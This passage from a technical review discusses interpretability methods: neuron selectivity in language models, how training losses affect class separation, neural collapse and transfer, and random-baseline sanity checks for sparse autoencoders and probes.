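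Neurons are more useful for inspecting a model if only a few of them matter at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one clearly dominant function. When the comparison passages were random text, short descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

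The number of neurons that matter still grows with the model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Part of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons came from the routing. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens into groups with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. These results concern the number of active neurons, so they don't contradict the estimate that most neurons have one function. But they mean that explaining a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of these neurons.

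The rotation argument helps explain why neurons in particular should separate features fairly well. A transformer applies an activation function to each neuron individually, but not to the residual stream. Linsefors expects compression in the residual stream for other reasons: it has to carry more information in fewer dimensions, and superposition in every layer would produce too much noise. If that is right, a penalty on neuron activations in a language model mostly targets a part of the network where ordinary training already separates features well.

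A constraint is easier to justify when nothing else fixes the axes, as in the output of a contrastive encoder that ends in a linear map. There, a sign constraint barely reduces accuracy. For a language model, it makes sense to check whether the existing neurons are good enough for the purpose before starting a new training run.

| Option | What it separates | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on activations | Concentrates each feature on few neurons | Worse fit if too strong; unrelated features can share a neuron by chance, and features that often coincide can merge |
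| Negative starting biases | Gave nearly every feature its own neuron in toy models | More neurons than features, and a decay rate to tune for each task |
| Penalty on squared overlaps | Makes the remaining directions perpendicular | Drops or merges features when they outnumber dimensions; requires known directions; no alignment with neurons |
| Decorrelation of neurons | Keeps neurons from duplicating information | No alignment with neurons, and no limit on superposition |
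| Non-negative contrastive learning | Aligns coordinates with groups of similar inputs | About one coordinate per group, some of them unused |
| BayesNCL | Makes coordinates more specific to one class | Suppresses features that classes share; sensitive to how training handles the gates |
| Mostly zero weights | Reduces connections, so circuits are smaller | Far more computation for the same ability |
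| Ordinary training, reading the existing neurons | Most neurons may already have one main job | Many neurons per prediction; the residual stream stays mixed |

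## Testing what a changed loss has changed

A network trained with a new loss may look easier to interpret for reasons largely unrelated to the loss. It may have trained for longer, had better-tuned settings or made fewer distinctions between its inputs. Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of nine losses and output penalties is a good example of how to rule out such explanations, although it measures transfer to new tasks instead of interpretability. Transfer is related to interpretability because a linear classifier trained on frozen representations is also a probe for features missing from the original labels.

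### A controlled comparison

Kornblith and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each objective, 72 in all, and about as many more for tuning. They used 50,046 images held out from the training set to choose the settings and stopping point for each loss. Softmax cross-entropy did best after 146 epochs and squared error after 196. They repeated the main measurements on Inception v3, a network without residual connections, and reached the same conclusions.

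The comparison has two limits. All nine objectives used the same weight decay, which can itself change the geometry. The squared error was also modified to use a target of 60 for the correct class and to weight that class's error nine times as heavily as any other class's.

### Comparing layers with centered kernel alignment

Neurons in two separately trained networks don't correspond to one another, so comparing them one by one isn't informative. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) instead compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two layers' representations of $n$ inputs, after subtracting each column's mean. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then contain the inner products between all pairs of inputs, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

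$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't change if either layer is rotated or rescaled, and the layers can have different widths.

Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA between all the blocks of 18 networks, two for each objective. Pairs of networks trained with the same loss from different random starts served as a control. Consistent differences between losses began at about block 13, in the last third of the network. The sparsity of activations was also broadly similar across losses in the earlier stages but differed in the last hidden layer. There, 92.8% of activations were nonzero with softmax cross-entropy, compared with fewer than 25% with squared error or cosine softmax, which uses the cosines between representations and readout vectors as logits.

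A high CKA doesn't guarantee that two layers store the same features. In the running example, the CKA between the triangle and the arrangement with a dropped feature is 0.89. The CKA between the triangle and three perpendicular directions in three dimensions is exactly 1, because the two have the same shape after centring. CKA therefore can't show whether a loss has caused superposition, and the similar early layers could still differ in ways CKA doesn't detect.

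### Higher accuracy, less transferable features

To measure how compact the classes were, Kornblith and colleagues used the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine between two representations. They compared its average within a class, $\bar d_{\text{within}}$, with its average over all pairs, $\bar d_{\text{total}}$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

This *class separation* is 0 if images of the same class are no closer to each other than to other images, and 1 if every class has shrunk to a point. The table compares it with accuracy on ImageNet and on a dataset of car models. The car accuracy comes from either training a linear readout on the frozen representations or fine-tuning the whole network.

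| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, linear readout | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Penalty on squared logits | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

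Cosine softmax gained 0.9 points on ImageNet but lost 23.6 points on cars. Across the losses, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. A linear readout could recover much less about anything other than the training classes from networks with sparse activations and compact classes, even though these networks might look easier to interpret.

Fine-tuning removed the gap on cars, probably because it changes the late layers, where the losses differ. But on SUN397, a collection of scenes, cosine softmax still reached only 56.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 63.4% for softmax cross-entropy. Someone inspecting a network can't rely on fine-tuning, because it produces a different network.

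Class separation does help with the original classes. When Kornblith and colleagues trained a new ImageNet readout on 40,000 validation images, softmax representations did worst and those with greater separation did much better. Slightly greater separation consistently helped on only one transfer dataset, which covers cat and dog breeds, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

Varying the temperature of cosine softmax changed the separation without changing the type of loss:

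| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 38.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax matched softmax cross-entropy in ImageNet accuracy and nearly matched it in class separation and accuracy on cars. Temperature mattered more here than the choice between the two losses. This is probably because a cosine difference of 0.1 becomes a logit difference of 10 at a temperature of 0.01 but only 1.25 at 0.08, so the network has to pull the classes further apart at the higher temperature to reach the same loss. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on cars by 13 points, so two networks with equal ImageNet accuracy can have very different representations.

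### Newer evidence on collapse and transfer

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found the same tradeoff, along with a benefit of collapse. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. More collapsed layers were better at detecting inputs from outside the training classes, but worse for transfer, meaning as a basis for learning new classes. Across the layers of a VGG network, the correlation between collapse and performance was 0.77 for detection and −0.60 for transfer. Layers at different depths also differ in other ways, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of collapse. In a direct comparison of losses, cross-entropy beat squared error by 17.7 points on transfer and 6.7 on detection.

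Harun and colleagues' remedy uses a different part of the network for each purpose. The main network, or encoder, has an additional penalty that keeps representations apart:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac1N\sum_{a}\log\Big(\min_{b\neq a}\|\bar h_a-\bar h_b\|\Big)$$

Here $\bar h_a$ is a representation scaled to length 1, and the penalty grows without limit as two representations merge. A fixed projector based on a simplex follows the encoder and encourages collapse. Transfer uses the encoder, while detection and the original classification use the whole network. In VGG, transfer error fell from 49.5% to 41.9% and detection error from 94.9% to 65.1%, while error on the original classes rose only from 12.2% to 12.6%.

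The penalty may not have caused most of the improvement in transfer, because Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch. When they kept batch normalization but used the rest of the method, the transfer error was 52.0%, higher than the baseline's. Transfer also improved much less in other architectures, by 1.7 points for a ResNet and 0.05 for a small vision transformer.

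*Neural Collapse by Design* reports the opposite relationship. NormFace, one of its normalized losses and close to cosine softmax, raised linear transfer to cars from 25.9% with cross-entropy to 29.7%. Koromilas and colleagues' own loss, NONL, raised it to 38.1%, and a fixed simplex readout lowered it to 9.8%. Temperature could explain part of the disagreement, because cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.01 also transferred better to cars than softmax cross-entropy. The two cross-entropy baselines, 25.9% and 60.3%, are so far apart that the training or the test must have differed considerably. Koromilas and colleagues measured collapse in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but used both datasets as transfer tasks, so the transfer results apparently come from other networks, which adds to the doubt about whether collapse explains the gain.

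An intermediate amount of collapse may work best. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) varied a coefficient that controls how much scatter remains within each class. Moderate scatter gave the best results on object detection and on learning from a few examples. But the object detection scores at coefficients of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 were 53.2, 53.3 and 53.1, too close to identify an optimum. The score dropped substantially only at 0.8, to 51.5.

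The direction of the scatter matters as well as its amount. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) considers collapse only along the directions that affect a decision. Scatter along those directions makes classes overlap, while scatter in other directions can preserve differences within a class. Class separation combines both kinds of scatter in one number, so two networks with the same score can differ in how much within-class detail they keep.

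### Training data and new data

Zhou and colleagues' claim that all losses produce largely identical features concerns training data at convergence, so it need not contradict these results. Kornblith and colleagues' networks were far from that state. Their class separation on the training images ranged from 0.349 to 0.845, whereas full collapse would give 1 for every loss. Longer training wouldn't necessarily have closed the gap, since the separation under softmax cross-entropy peaked early and then fell.

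Even identical representations of the training images wouldn't guarantee identical representations of new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the scatter of representations around their class means, divided by the spread of those means, separately for training and test images. They used several architectures on five image datasets and trained until the training loss was close to zero. The representations of training images usually collapsed onto their class means, but those of test images never did.

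The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the scatter of the test images fell while that of the training images rose. They note that this happens because training time is finite, since with unlimited training the training scatter should vanish for any number of images.

Collapse on test data wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If it maps every image to one of two points, no readout can identify the original ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy. Hui and colleagues trained a network on a similar task, with eight CIFAR-10 classes in two groups, and saved copies at different stages of training. The more collapsed copies did worse when fine-tuned on the original eight classes.

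Fine-tuning did not repair the damage here, although it mostly did in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. The difference could be because a network trained to separate 1,000 classes has to preserve many more distinctions than one trained to separate two. The more collapsed copies may also have trained for longer, so collapse isn't the only possible cause.

A network can also have perfectly collapsed representations without any change in how it classifies images. Hui and colleagues describe adding layers that convert the network's predicted class into a vector with a 1 for that class and 0 elsewhere. Every test image then maps to one of $K$ points, but the predictions and all the earlier layers stay the same.

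### Checks for an interpretability claim

Optimizing a transparency score can improve the score without improving transparency. The following checks make it easier to tell the difference:

| Check | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The network looks simpler because it makes fewer distinctions |
| Equal compute | The difference comes from longer training |
| Several random seeds | The result depends on one unusual run |
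| Regularization tuned separately for each loss | The shared setting happens to suit one loss better |
| The same analysis tool on both networks | The difference comes from the tool's settings |
| Comparison with random directions | Almost any set of directions would score as well |
| Interventions | The network doesn't use the features that the tool found |

Matching networks on accuracy can conflict with matching them on compute. In the comparison of nine losses, networks trained with squared error ran for about a third longer than those trained with softmax cross-entropy, because training was stopped at the best point for each loss. Reporting results at several stages of training avoids having to choose one definition of a fair comparison. Kornblith and colleagues did this for transfer and separation, and their conclusions held.

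Accuracy is especially important to check when simpler representations score better. Only four components accounted for most of the variance in the vision transformer with a Euclidean harmonic readout, but the model was also eleven points less accurate. Tuning each loss separately matters because the same weight decay affects losses differently, as it did for harmonic loss and cross-entropy. Training each loss at several weight decays and comparing networks of similar accuracy would show whether an advantage depends on one setting. The same applies to the learning rate, which was ten times higher for the harmonic GPT-2 than for its baseline.

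The same tool may need different settings for each network, but the procedure for choosing them should be the same. If a new loss shrinks the spread of a feature by a factor of ten, a linear probe needs weights ten times as large to read it, which makes a squared penalty on those weights a hundred times as large. A fixed penalty could therefore make a faint feature appear to be missing. Kornblith and colleagues avoided this by choosing the penalty from 45 values on held-out data.

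### Comparison with random directions

Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for comparing networks, but their scores can be high even when the directions they use for reconstruction are nearly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first fixed the reconstruction directions at random values. The second fixed the encoder's weights at random values instead; these weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent. The third let the reconstruction directions move, but kept the cosine between each direction and its starting direction at or above 0.8.

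The restricted autoencoders were trained on Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, and compared with fully trained ones on the standard tests. To test interpretability, one language model described each latent from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. The predictions had an accuracy of 0.87 for the restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. When a single latent had to identify a concept such as sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72.

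Among the restricted versions, the looser one explained 79% of the variance, close to the 85% for full training, while the one with fixed reconstruction directions explained only 58%. The looser version can still learn a lot, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves more than a third of a direction's squared length free to change. With fixed encoder weights, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Training therefore improves the directions, but a high score alone doesn't show that it has found the network's features.

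The size of these gaps matters when comparing losses. Suppose the latents from a standard network score 0.87 for interpretability, and those from a network trained with a new loss score 0.90. That improvement is no larger than the gap between nearly random and fully trained directions in the same network. Running the restricted versions on both networks would show whether the new loss widens the gap between restricted and fully trained versions or only raises every score.

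Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If a new loss made a network store more of its rare features, these autoencoders could easily fail to show it.

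### Testing whether a feature is used

A probe can find information in a representation that the network never uses. Suppose the last hidden layer stores a dog's breed along a direction perpendicular to every readout vector. A probe could read the breed perfectly, but removing that direction wouldn't change any of the network's answers. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in a representation to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale, while those near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

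Such interventions can also reveal interference. In the triangle from the running example, suppose feature 1 is active, so that $h = (1,0)$. Removing the part of $h$ along feature 2's direction gives $(0.75, 0.43)$. The score for feature 1 drops from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 2 was absent. With three perpendicular directions, the same intervention would leave feature 1 unchanged. A comparison between losses should therefore report the side effects of each intervention as well as its intended effect.

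Korznikov and colleagues used an editing test called RAVEL. It replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan and whether other facts stay the same, such as the language people in Paris speak. The score is the average of the two results.

Even this test needs a random baseline. In one type of autoencoder, the looser baseline scored as high as 0.78, above the 0.72–0.74 or so for full training, while the baseline with fixed reconstruction directions reached only 0.57–0.62. The test is trained to choose which of more than 70,000 latents to replace, so it can probably build a working edit from directions that don't individually match the model's features. A successful edit shows that the combined change affects the model's behaviour. To show that a new loss made individual features easier to control, the edits would have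 to beat the random baseline by more in the new network than in the standard one.
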